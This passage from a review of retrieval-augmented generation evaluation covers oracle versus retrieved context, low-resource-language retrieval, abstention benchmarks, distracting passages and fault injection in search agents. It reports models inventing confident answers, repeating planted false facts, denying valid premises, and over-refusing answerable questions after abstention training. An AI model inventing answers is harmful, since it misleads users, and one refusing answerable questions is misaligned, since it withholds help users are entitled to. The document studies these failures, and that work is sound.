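However, the CVQA oracle text reveals the answer. The dataset has no gold passages, so another model wrote a caption for each picture after seeing the question and the correct answer. For a question about which part of the Romanian flag reflects a historical period, the caption states that the central emblem does. A score near 100% is therefore unsurprising, and no retriever could be expected to find a passage that fits the question so exactly.

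WorldCuisines is a fairer test because its oracle context is a human-written description of the dish. Models scored 57% to 80% with oracle context and 46% to 66% with mmE5 retrieval. Individual models scored 4 to 17 points lower with retrieval, compared with 23 to 33 points lower on CVQA. The WorldCuisines range is probably closer to the loss that retrieval causes.

Anugraha and colleagues also report that the gap widens as models get larger. This is broadly true on WorldCuisines, but on CVQA the gap narrows, for example from 33 points for the smallest Qwen3 model to 23 for the largest.

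For low-resource languages, the biggest limitation is that the paper does not break down the gap between oracle and retrieved context by language. The gap could be twice as large in Amharic as in Spanish, or the same. The paper does report that when the oracle text was changed from English to the language of the question, accuracy fell by as much as 32 points in low-resource languages, even though the text still contained the answer. How often these models answer correctly once they have the correct passage therefore depends heavily on the passage's language.

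### Oracle results for each language

A more recent experiment, in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), does separate the languages. It kept 830 difficult research questions in English and translated their gold documents into 11 other languages. In one condition, a search agent could query the collection without limit. In the other, it received all the gold documents directly. The table shows percentages for the agent Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

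| Language of the gold documents | Gold documents found | Correct with search | Correct with oracle context |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 42.9 | 92.9 |
| Seven high-resource languages (average) | 28.5 | 18.4 | 89.7 |
| Swahili | 23.7 | 17.4 | 89.9 |
| Wolof | 20.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 |
| Yoruba | 15.4 | 7.2 | 94.2 |
| Zulu | 12.4 | 4.3 | 78.3 |

This agent could read the documents in most of these languages almost as well as in English. But when it had to search for them, it answered 43% of questions correctly with English documents and only 4% to 17% with documents in the four African languages, so most of the loss in accuracy came from search.

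That conclusion depends on the model. GPT-OSS-20B scored 91% with English oracle documents but 61% with Wolof and 67% with Zulu ones, so reading was a serious problem for it as well. Putting the question and instructions into the documents' language lowered its oracle accuracy, averaged over all the languages, from 78% to 72%. A Zulu speaker who asks in Zulu may therefore get worse answers than the table suggests.

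The setup probably exaggerates the difficulty of search. The wrong documents stayed in English, so a Yoruba gold document was ranked against English documents for an English query. As in other mixed-language collections, the retriever may favour passages in the query's language. The gold documents would not have this disadvantage in an all-Yoruba collection.

The differences between individual languages are also uncertain. Each language had its own set of about 69 questions, and the agent ran once. A score of 17% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the gap between Swahili and Wolof is weak evidence of a real difference.

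### Questions that need several passages

Retrieval losses grow quickly when an answer depends on more than one passage. Suppose a retriever finds each passage with the same probability, independently of the others. With the two Amharic recall figures, the chance of finding every passage is:

| Passages needed | Recall 0.621 | Recall 0.930 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
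| 2 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

With the invented rates of 85% and 15%, answer accuracy with the weaker retriever would fall from 0.58 on questions that need one passage to 0.42 on questions that need two, a loss of 16 points. With the stronger retriever it would fall from 0.80 to 0.76, a loss of about 5 points.

Real passages are not independent, but the effect is easy to see in practice. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used an OpenAI embedding model to search 609 English news articles, split into 256-token passages, for the answers to 2,255 questions. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles.

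| Passages retrieved | At least one gold fact found | All gold facts found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

With ten passages retrieved, the retriever did well on one measure, but it found all the facts for only 8% of questions that require an inference across articles. Metrics such as MRR@10 would not show this problem because they count only the first gold passage.

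The later passages are hard to find partly because the question may not name their subject. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. A search finds the page on Nancy Lincoln, but the answer is on the page for Thomas Lincoln, whom the question doesn't name. Of the gold pages that four search agents never found on HotpotQA, 53% to 73% were one link away from a page near the top of their results.

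A system can also find a passage and then lose it. Chen and colleagues split the chance of a complete prompt into two parts:

P(all evidence in the prompt) = P(all found) × P(all kept, given all found)

An agent searched repeatedly, and its results were merged with reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) and cut to the top ten passages. On one dataset, the share of complete prompts peaked after a few searches, then fell by 10.9 points as the agent continued. Many later queries nearly repeated earlier ones, so passages that were retrieved repeatedly pushed out gold passages that only one search had found. Taking results from each list in turn avoided the decline.

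The same difficulty appears in specialised subjects, though the sample is small. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) counts any of several alternative sets of passages as complete evidence. Even so, its main systems found a complete set in the top 20 results for only 7 to 9 of 15 multi-step questions.

Even these counts can overstate retrieval quality. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) describes cases where the retriever returns the labelled passage, but the passage lacks the fact needed for that step of the question. An ordinary recall score would count these cases as hits.

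### What the news experiment says about answers

Banerjee and colleagues then scored answers to a pilot sample of 50 questions. In the oracle condition, each model received all the articles containing gold facts, mixed with 20 other articles. The prompts asked for an answer and its supporting lines. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Top 10 passages | Top 200 passages | Gold articles plus 20 others |
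|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 76 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 74 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 66 | 78 |

With ten passages, the models scored 26 to 34 points below the oracle condition. These scores come from only 50 questions, so each has a margin of error of up to about 14 points, but three open-weight models showed gaps of 13 to 36 points on a sample of 200.

The comparison is unequal, because the retriever had to search all 609 articles while the oracle condition narrowed the choice to the gold articles and 20 others. Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of picking the right articles from a much larger collection. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with the retriever limited to the same small set of articles.

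They matched the collections in a second experiment, on questions about research papers. The model read either the same 11 papers in full or three paragraphs retrieved from them. On the 38 answerable questions, reading the full papers scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap was smaller than in the first experiment, which suggests that the unequal collections affected the earlier result, although the questions also differed and most did not require searching across several papers.

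Over all 50 questions in that experiment, the two conditions looked much closer. Models that received only three paragraphs more often marked questions as unanswerable. This was wrong for the answerable questions but right for the other 12, so the average hid many of the retrieval failures.

The pilot also shows that a model can answer correctly with incomplete evidence. With ten passages, the retriever found all the gold facts for 28% of the pilot questions, yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly. It therefore answered at least 32% of the questions correctly with a gold fact missing.

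The paper's title overstates how much retrieval is at fault if citations matter. The three models gave a correct answer and cited all the gold facts for only 8% to 28% of questions even with every gold article in the prompt, so a better retriever would not fix this problem.

### Memory and misleading passages

A model may be able to answer a question from memory, so comparing retrieved with oracle context does not show whether retrieval was useful. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) treats memory as a separate route to a correct answer and notes that retrieval can lower accuracy when the model's memory is good enough. In the Amharic example, a model that could answer more than 58% of the questions from memory would do better without EmbeddingGemma's passages.

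Retrieved passages lowered the accuracy of some of the larger models in the picture experiment. On CVQA, Gemma 3 27B scored 74.3% with no passages, 72.6% with retrieved passages and 98.6% with oracle context. Retrieval therefore fell 26 points short of oracle context, but the system would also have scored slightly higher with no search at all. A third run with no passages is worth including in any oracle experiment because it can reveal this second problem.

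The oracle comparison also doesn't show how much of the loss comes from passages that mislead the model. When retrieval misses the correct passage, the model may fail because it lacks the information or because a wrong passage changed an answer it would have gotten right. Anugraha and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure among CVQA questions that models had answered correctly without passages. The models still got 95% to 100% of these questions right when the retrieved text was highly relevant, but only 40% to 60% when it was largely irrelevant.

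Irrelevant passages probably caused much of that drop, but the questions may differ as well. A retriever is more likely to fail on obscure questions, and on a four-option test some of the original correct answers to such questions would have been lucky guesses. Separating the two explanations requires testing the same question with different passages.

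## Experiments that supply missing, irrelevant or false passages

When researchers withhold the passage that contains the answer, supply irrelevant passages, or change a fact in a relevant one, models often answer anyway. Their error rates vary widely, even among models that do about equally well when given the right passage.

### Four outcomes

If a user asks for the height of the Kariba Dam, which is 128 metres, and the search misses the passage that gives it, four things can happen.

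| Outcome | Possible answer | What the cited passage gives |
|---|---|---|
| The model abstains | It could not find the height | No height |
| It answers correctly from memory | 128 metres | No height |
| It invents an answer | 112 metres | No height |
| It repeats an error in a passage | 182 metres | 182 metres |

When a model abstains, the user loses time but isn't misled. A correct answer from memory is useful, but the user can't tell it apart from an invented one because the cited passage supports neither. Checking the citation protects the user against invented answers, but an error repeated from the passage is the hardest to catch because the same check makes it look more reliable.

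Systems sometimes invent answers that sound cautious. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) asked a system how much money a company had raised in December 2018. It answered that the company had raised none, although the passages contained nothing about fundraising that month. When asked where another company's shares traded, the system named the New York Stock Exchange, apparently because irrelevant passages mentioned New York.

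### When the passages don't contain the answer

The 2024 dataset NoMIRACL covers the same 18 languages as MIRACL and keeps the unanswerable questions that MIRACL left out. It has two sets of questions. In the non-relevant set, every passage is irrelevant, and the model should report that the answer is missing. In the relevant set, at least one passage is relevant.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions in the non-relevant set that the model answers anyway, and the error rate is the share of questions in the relevant set for which it fails to recognise the relevant passage. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a model that always answered would have a hallucination rate of 100% and an error rate of 0%, and one that always abstained would have the reverse.

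On NoMIRACL, Llama 2 and Orca 2 had hallucination rates above 88%. Mistral and Llama 3 hallucinated less, but their error rates reached up to 74.9%. GPT-4 had the best balance between the two rates. These models are now old. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) ran newer ones, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, on NoMIRACL's English questions, but they were testing search metrics, not updating the two rates.

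Newer models still have trouble deciding when to refuse to answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested over 30 models on passages with deliberately introduced flaws. Even leading models could fall below 50% accuracy on this decision when the prompt contained several documents. Using larger models or longer reasoning did not improve accuracy.

### Judging whether the context is sufficient

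A passage can be relevant without containing enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

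A passage can count as sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. One that wrongly gave the Kariba Dam's height as 182 metres would count, so this method cannot detect answers that repeat a passage's errors.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions and their contexts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example but not the correct answers, matched 93% of the labels, so the researchers used it to label larger datasets. The table shows the results, in percent, for five models from 2024 on the hand-labelled questions.

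| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Correct, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so these percentages have margins of error of up to about 14 points. The gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o is probably still real. The two models were about equally accurate when the context was sufficient, but when it was insufficient, Gemini gave more than twice as many wrong answers as GPT-4o.

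These rates affect how much a better retriever helps. As a rough illustration, take the Amharic retrievers' hit rates of 0.621 and 0.930, and treat hits as sufficient context and misses as insufficient. With Gemini 1.5 Pro and the weaker retriever, the share of wrong answers would be:

0.621 × 0.143 + 0.379 × 0.404 ≈ 0.24

The stronger retriever would reduce this share to 0.16. With GPT-4o, it would reduce the share only from 0.14 to 0.13, and would help mainly by turning abstentions into correct answers.

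Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. On three larger English datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 33% to 61% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Sometimes the model had the answer from its training or got a yes-or-no question right by chance. In other cases, the passages supplied one fact and the model supplied the rest from its training.

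Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when the model should abstain. In the best case, Gemma on HotpotQA, this raised accuracy on answered questions by over 10 points compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts.

### Whether retrieval encourages guessing

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstain less often when given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer, but the figures do not separate questions the models should have answered from those they should not have.

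In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) separated the two. They built a search collection from the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions answerable from that version and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later. They ran 27 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 40 configurations. The table shows average percentages.

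| Measure | No retrieval | One search | Up to three rounds of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the gap on unanswerable questions | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

A single search made models much more likely to acknowledge missing information. Letting them search again partly reversed this gain and raised accuracy by less than a point. Rewriting the query and reranking the results also made all 12 models less likely to acknowledge missing information. The extra searches added new queries and more text to the prompt, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

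One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older wiki listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and so provided 0 points. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B invented a value of 8, but it abstained when given the passages.

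Thakur and colleagues call Qwen3's reply a premise denial and count it as a failure. A player who has the armour would notice the mistake, but someone asking whether a new law exists might believe the denial. Premise denials were common in recent Qwen models, and neither newer nor larger models were reliably better at acknowledging gaps.

Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis show that leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack the answer. These tests measure knowledge without retrieval, so the models may behave differently when given passages.

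### The cost of abstaining too often

Training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it could have answered. In the DeclineCraft test, Trust-Align 3B acknowledged that information was missing for 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Such training can also fail. Joren and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers in a set of training examples with "I don't know" and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on them. The model's abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to at most 2.2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

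A system can look safe because it refuses many questions. *MTRACE* (2025) describes a French and English question-answering system that refused all 10 unanswerable test questions, but also 18 of the 40 answerable ones (45%).

Irrelevant text can also stop a model from using its memory. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), one unrelated English paragraph placed before the question led three small models to decline 81% to 99.8% of questions. They seemed to treat the task as a reading test and to decline because the paragraph lacked the answer. A failed search could therefore leave a user worse off than no search, even if none of the model's answers are false.

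### Passages that look relevant

Some irrelevant passages do much more harm than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model a question and one irrelevant passage, with an instruction to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

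A score near 0 means the model almost always recognises that the answer is missing, and a score near 1 means it almost always answers. One type of distracting passage covers a closely related topic. For a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, it might give his son's birth date. Another type mentions a wrong answer but denies it.

Irrelevant passages were most distracting when they ranked near the top of the search results, and reranking made the top few more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant passage is more likely to mislead the language model if the search system ranks it highly. This may help explain why reranking and query rewriting reduced abstention in the Minecraft test.

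Distracting passages cause errors even when the gold passage is in the prompt. Trappolini and colleagues gave six models questions from Natural Questions, each with one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points when they replaced weakly distracting passages (distracting effect below 0.2) with strongly distracting ones (above 0.8). Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 90.3% to 83.5%, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 87.8% to 78.7%. Recall was the same in both conditions, so a retrieval score based on gold passages alone would not reflect this loss.

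A weak retriever in a low-resource language might cause less harm per miss than a strong one in English if its wrong passages are so far off topic that the model ignores them, though it would still miss more often. Neither study tested this.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, traced how information moved through Llama 3 8B as it answered questions. When the model was right, information passed through more intermediate steps and came from more parts of the text, whereas when it was wrong, it relied more on its early layers and on text that matched the question only superficially. Harder questions could produce the same pattern, so this comparison alone does not show that shallow processing caused the errors.

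Irrelevant passages may also lead to an answer that contains true but useless advice. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) evaluates a maternal-health assistant for places with poor internet access. After retrieving off-topic passages, the assistant added advice about itching to a response about swelling and headache, which can be signs of a dangerous blood-pressure condition in pregnancy. But some bad passages did not mislead it. When a user asked about an unidentified tablet for nausea, the assistant refused to recommend it, even though the search had returned self-care advice.

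### A false fact in the middle of a search

An agent that searches several times may recover from a bad result. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested this in *When Failures Propagate* with a benchmark called AgenticRAG-FP. They ran an agent on a question that needed several searches, introduced a known fault into the result of one chosen step and let the agent continue. The agent wrote its own later queries and decided when to answer, so it could repair the damage or make it worse.

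In the false-fact test, the researchers changed one fact in an otherwise relevant passage. If the passage contained the final answer, they changed that. If not, they changed a name that the agent had used in a later query or, if there was none, another name or number. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, searched with BM25 and answered questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

| Step with the false fact | Runs | Repeated the false fact | Answered correctly | Derailed |
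|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 10% | 71% | 19% |
| 2 | 168 | 12% | 70% | 18% |
| 3 | 48 | 17% | 27% | 56% |

"Derailed" covers every other wrong outcome, including a different false answer and a failure to answer, even though these would affect a user quite differently.

Agents recovered from most false facts at the first two steps but only about a quarter at the third. One likely reason is that they had fewer searches left to find the correct fact. The type of question may also explain some of the drop, because the third-step results come only from MuSiQue, while the others include HotpotQA.

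The agents repeated a false fact most often when it replaced the answer itself, doing so in 15% of those runs. They repeated 7% of the false names that linked one step to the next and none of the other false details. The false fact appeared in a later query in only 6% of the runs that had one. Most failures therefore came from a broken chain of searches, not from copying the false fact.

In a second test with more visible faults, Pothuru and colleagues emptied the search results, replaced them with irrelevant documents, or added a false or outdated claim. They used only questions that the agent had originally answered correctly. On three-step MuSiQue questions, the agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a dense retriever recovered in 82% to 84% of runs, whichever step had the fault. It recovered in at least 96% of runs on HotpotQA, but a version using BM25 recovered in only 53% to 65% on the harder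 FRAMES questions.

The tests differ in their retrievers and questions, so they don't show how much more harmful a hidden false fact is than an empty result. An empty result at least gives the agent an obvious reason to search again.

Real retrieval failures may be harder to repair than these simulated ones. The passage was altered only in the agent's record of its search, so a second search of the collection, which was still correct, could find the true fact. If a retriever handles Yoruba poorly, a second Yoruba search may fail for the same reason as the first. On the other hand, Pothuru and colleagues did not rerun the agents without a fault, so some of the failed runs might have gone wrong anyway, because the models' outputs vary from run to run.

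### Finding the faulty step

After a wrong answer, a developer would normally read the record of the agent's searches to see where the agent went wrong. Pothuru and colleagues tested several ways of doing this automatically. Because they had introduced each fault themselves, they knew which step had caused the failure. The table shows how often each method identified that step in the failed runs from the second test.

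| Method | Fault at step 1 | Fault at step 2 | Fault at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always blame step 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model as judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Repair one step and keep the others | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The coverage method checks how many words of the correct final answer appear in the passages from each step, then labels the earliest step with too few as faulty. But the first search in a three-step question rarely finds the final answer even when everything works, so the method labeled step 1 as faulty in 96 of the 100 failed runs. Its score of 0.91 therefore does not show that it can locate faults.

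The other two methods are not much better than guessing, since a random choice among three steps would be right about a third of the time. All three methods used the correct answer, which a developer investigating a real complaint may not have.

One example shows why the record is hard to interpret. The question asked for the president of the new country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the birth country of Satyo Husodo. In the original run, the agent took three steps:

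1. It searched for Husodo's birth country and found Indonesia.
2. It searched for Indonesia's partner in the commission and found East Timor.
3. It searched for East Timor's president and found Francisco Guterres, the correct answer.

Pothuru and colleagues then changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the results of step 2. The agent continued searching and finally replied that the president's name was not available. Its later queries never included "Chris Harrison", so they showed no direct sign of the change.

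The method that repairs one step and keeps the others unchanged correctly identified step 2 as the source of the error. The coverage method selected step 1, as did the method that repairs a step and then lets the agent redo everything after it. The language model judge selected step 3. The error itself was unusual, because it put a person's name in place of a country. A plausible wrong country might have led the agent to confidently name the wrong president.

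False facts were somewhat easier to locate than the other faults. The judge identified the right step in 43% to 57% of failed runs, depending on which step contained the false fact. Repairing one step at a time identified the right step in 88% of failed runs when the false fact was at step 1 and 59% when it was at step 2. However, this method starts with step 1 and stops as soon as a repair produces the correct answer, which favours early steps. Pothuru and colleagues allowed it only two attempts in this test, so it never reached step 3.

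### How much of the evidence is in English

Almost all of this evidence is in English. The experiments on sufficient context, distracting passages, the Minecraft wiki and agents' search steps all used English questions and passages. Leung and colleagues also used Chinese, and *MTRACE* used French, but neither is a low-resource language.

NoMIRACL is the main exception, though its published rates are for older models. Another multilingual benchmark, *MEMERAG* (2025), is designed to avoid failed retrieval. If none of BM25's top five passages has a human label of relevant, the benchmark replaces the fifth with a passage that does.

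There is some evidence that models stick less closely to supplied text in low-resource languages. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) trained programs to detect unsupported words in answers in 30 European languages. Hallucination rates were consistently higher in lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic, where up to 60% of answers from the small Qwen3-0.6B model contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally did better. The detectors were trained on artificial errors and may be less accurate in Icelandic, so measurement error could explain part of the difference between languages.

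## Correlations between retrieval scores and answer quality

Developers often compare retrievers by retrieval scores alone, because generating and grading answers for every candidate is slow and expensive. Retrievers with better scores lead to better answers on average, but the relationship is loose. Developers can use the scores to identify a poor retriever, but often can't tell from them which of several decent ones will give the best answers. The relationship is much tighter when a question depends on one particular document.

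### Counting the facts in a long answer

A long report is rarely just right or wrong, so evaluators list the facts that a good report should contain, called nuggets. Nugget coverage is the share of these facts that appear in the report with a citation to a document that contains them. Suppose a report on the Kariba Dam should give its height, the year it opened and the number of people it displaced. A report that gives all three but cites the wrong document for the height has a nugget coverage of 2/3.

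α-nDCG scores the retriever on the same facts. It works like nDCG but gives less credit for repetition. If m documents higher in the list already contain a fact, the next document that contains it earns (1 − α)ᵐ for that fact, usually with α = 0.5. In this example, each document contains one fact.

| Rank | Discount | List 1 | Gain | List 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Height | 1 | Height | 1 |
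| 2 | 0.63 | Height | 0.5 | Year | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Year | 1 | People displaced | 1 |
| Discounted total | | | 1.82 | | 2.13 |

List 2 is the best possible result, so List 1 scores 1.82/2.13, or 0.85. Ordinary nDCG would give both lists a perfect score because every document is relevant. But a model given only List 1 can't cite a source for the number of people displaced.

### Fifteen retrieval set-ups

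In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested whether better retrieval scores correlate with better nugget coverage. They built 15 retrieval set-ups from five first-stage retrievers, each used alone or with one of two rerankers. They ran these on 19 report requests over NeuCLIR's Chinese, Persian and Russian news, and on 55 short English questions over web pages.

Each set-up supplied documents to several answer-writing pipelines built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The simplest searched once, with the user's query. Two others added queries written by the model, for a total of three or ten. The fourth, tested only on the news, searched repeatedly to fill gaps that the model identified in its evidence.

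The table gives correlations with nugget coverage, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The per-topic columns compare individual ranked lists with the answers written from them. For the other columns, Samuel and colleagues first averaged each set-up's scores over all topics.

| Collection and pipeline | Per topic, α-nDCG | Per topic, relevance nDCG | Across set-ups, α-nDCG | Across set-ups, relevance nDCG |
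|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| News, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| News, ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| News, repeated search | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| English, one query | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| English, three queries | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| English, ten queries | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

For individual news reports, ordinary relevance nDCG barely predicts coverage, while α-nDCG predicts it moderately well. Samuel and colleagues conclude that coverage-based scores are the better guide. Their advantage is less clear for choosing a retriever, because relevance nDCG does about as well as α-nDCG in most comparisons across set-ups.

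Retrieval scores can correlate strongly with answer quality even when a large gain in retrieval improves answers only slightly. On the news reports, moving from BM25 alone to learned sparse retrieval raised α-nDCG from 0.349 to 0.658, but single-query coverage only from 0.449 to 0.518. The set-up with the highest α-nDCG, 0.720, had a coverage of 0.568. Dense retrieval without a reranker had a higher coverage, 0.587, despite a lower α-nDCG of 0.627.

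The correlation of 0.81 also depends heavily on the three lowest-scoring set-ups, and falls to 0.09 without them. Some drop is normal when the range of scores narrows, and averages over 19 topics are noisy. Still, the α-nDCG scores would hardly have helped a developer choose among the other 12 set-ups.

For news, the correlation between retrieval scores and answer quality fell as the pipelines searched more, from 0.81 with one query to 0.29 with repeated search. Extra searches can make up for a weak retriever. With BM25, the ten-query pipeline reached a coverage of 0.570, more than the single-query pipeline reached with learned sparse retrieval. However, with only 15 set-ups, the margin of error for the 0.29 correlation runs from about −0.26 to 0.70.

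The English results don't show the same decline, since the ten-query pipeline has the highest correlation there. The low correlation for three queries comes mostly from one run with a coverage of 0.263, while every other run scored above 0.5. Leaving that run out raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.70.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Question difficulty alone can create a correlation, as Brabant (2026) warns in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, a study of one company's system on 96 French questions. A score that measured only how easy each question was would correlate with answer quality, but it couldn't help compare retrievers because they would all get the same score.

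The per-topic correlations in the news experiment also have this weakness, because they pool easy and hard topics. Comparing different searches for the same question avoids it.

### The best wording for search

Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* GPT-4o wrote 30 alternative versions of each of 56 English questions. The system searched with every version and wrote an answer from the top five passages each time. The table shows average scores when each question uses the version chosen by a given rule. "Essential facts" is a strict nugget score for the answer.

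| Version chosen | BM25, nDCG@5 | BM25, essential facts | Dense, nDCG@5 | Dense, essential facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.285 | 0.227 | 0.557 | 0.328 |
| Best search results | 0.644 | 0.344 | 0.723 | 0.354 |
| Best answer | 0.374 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.569 |
| Contains the rarest word | 0.360 | 0.377 | 0.532 | 0.386 |

The version with the best search results usually didn't have the best answer. Choosing the version with the rarest word requires no search, yet it gave better answers than choosing the version with the best nDCG@5.

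Most of the difference may not have come from something nDCG missed in the passages, because the language model also received the reworded question, and some versions included a passage that GPT-4o had written as a possible answer. A version could therefore improve the answer without improving the search. Changing the search query while keeping the question in the prompt fixed would give a cleaner test. The scores in the "best answer" row are also somewhat inflated, because picking the best of 31 answers favours lucky ones.

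### Losing a near neighbour

To save time, systems with large dense indexes usually use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which doesn't compare the query with every passage and so misses some that an exact search would return. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, simulated these misses on five English collections. They took the ten passages nearest to each query, replaced up to six of them with the next-nearest ones and had Llama 3.1 8B write an answer.

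As recall of the exact neighbours fell from 1.0 to 0.4, a language model's grades for the answers varied by less than 1% on the three datasets with human-written reference answers. On HotpotQA, the grades stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 out of 10. Grades that high are surprising for a small model answering questions that need two passages, so lenient grading may have hidden the loss of some correct answers.

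Recall here means the share of the ten nearest vectors that the search returned, whether or not those passages were useful. A search that finds nine of the ten has a recall of 0.9, but if the tenth is the only passage with the answer, the search's recall of gold passages is zero.

Missing some of the nearest passages matters less when more of them contain the answer. Suppose a search keeps four of the ten nearest passages at random. If only one of the ten contains the answer, the chance of losing it is 60%. If three do, the chance of losing all three is 17%, and if five do, the chance of losing all five is 2%. The passages returned in place of the missing six may also contain the answer. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis did not measure how often the search kept a passage containing the answer.

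They recommend judging approximate search by how much farther away its results are than the true nearest neighbours. This measure works for comparing index software, but it can't detect a poor encoder. An exact search with an encoder that handles Amharic badly would get a perfect score even if it never found the answer.

### When one document is necessary

These effects are small, even though the gaps between retrieved and oracle context are large, because a system can still answer correctly when a search misses a passage. Other passages may repeat the fact, the model may have learned it in training, or a later search may find it.

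Samuel and colleagues tested articles written from videos and found that the model was probably relying on memory. Across ten retrieval set-ups, coverage stayed between 87% and 91% and had a correlation of −0.58 with retrieval quality, measured by α-nDCG. The topics were major news events, which the model had probably seen in training, and the coverage score did not require citations.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined questions that depend on obscure documents. They gave six agents the same retriever and 830 difficult English questions. On 366 of the questions, some agents found a document containing the answer and others did not. Agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not.

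The comparison uses the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Agents that search well may also reason well, which could account for some of it, but the 2.2% shows that memory and guessing almost never worked. Searching longer didn't help much either. Unsuccessful runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, and most of the extra searches found nothing new.

Repeated search can still make up for much of a retriever's weakness. On the same questions, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single search with the full question put 1.2% of the supporting documents in the top five with BM25 and 14.5% with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Over more than 20 searches, GPT-5 found 61.7% of them with BM25 and 79.0% with the dense retriever. The dense retriever still gave a clear advantage in accuracy, with 70.1% compared with 55.9% for BM25.

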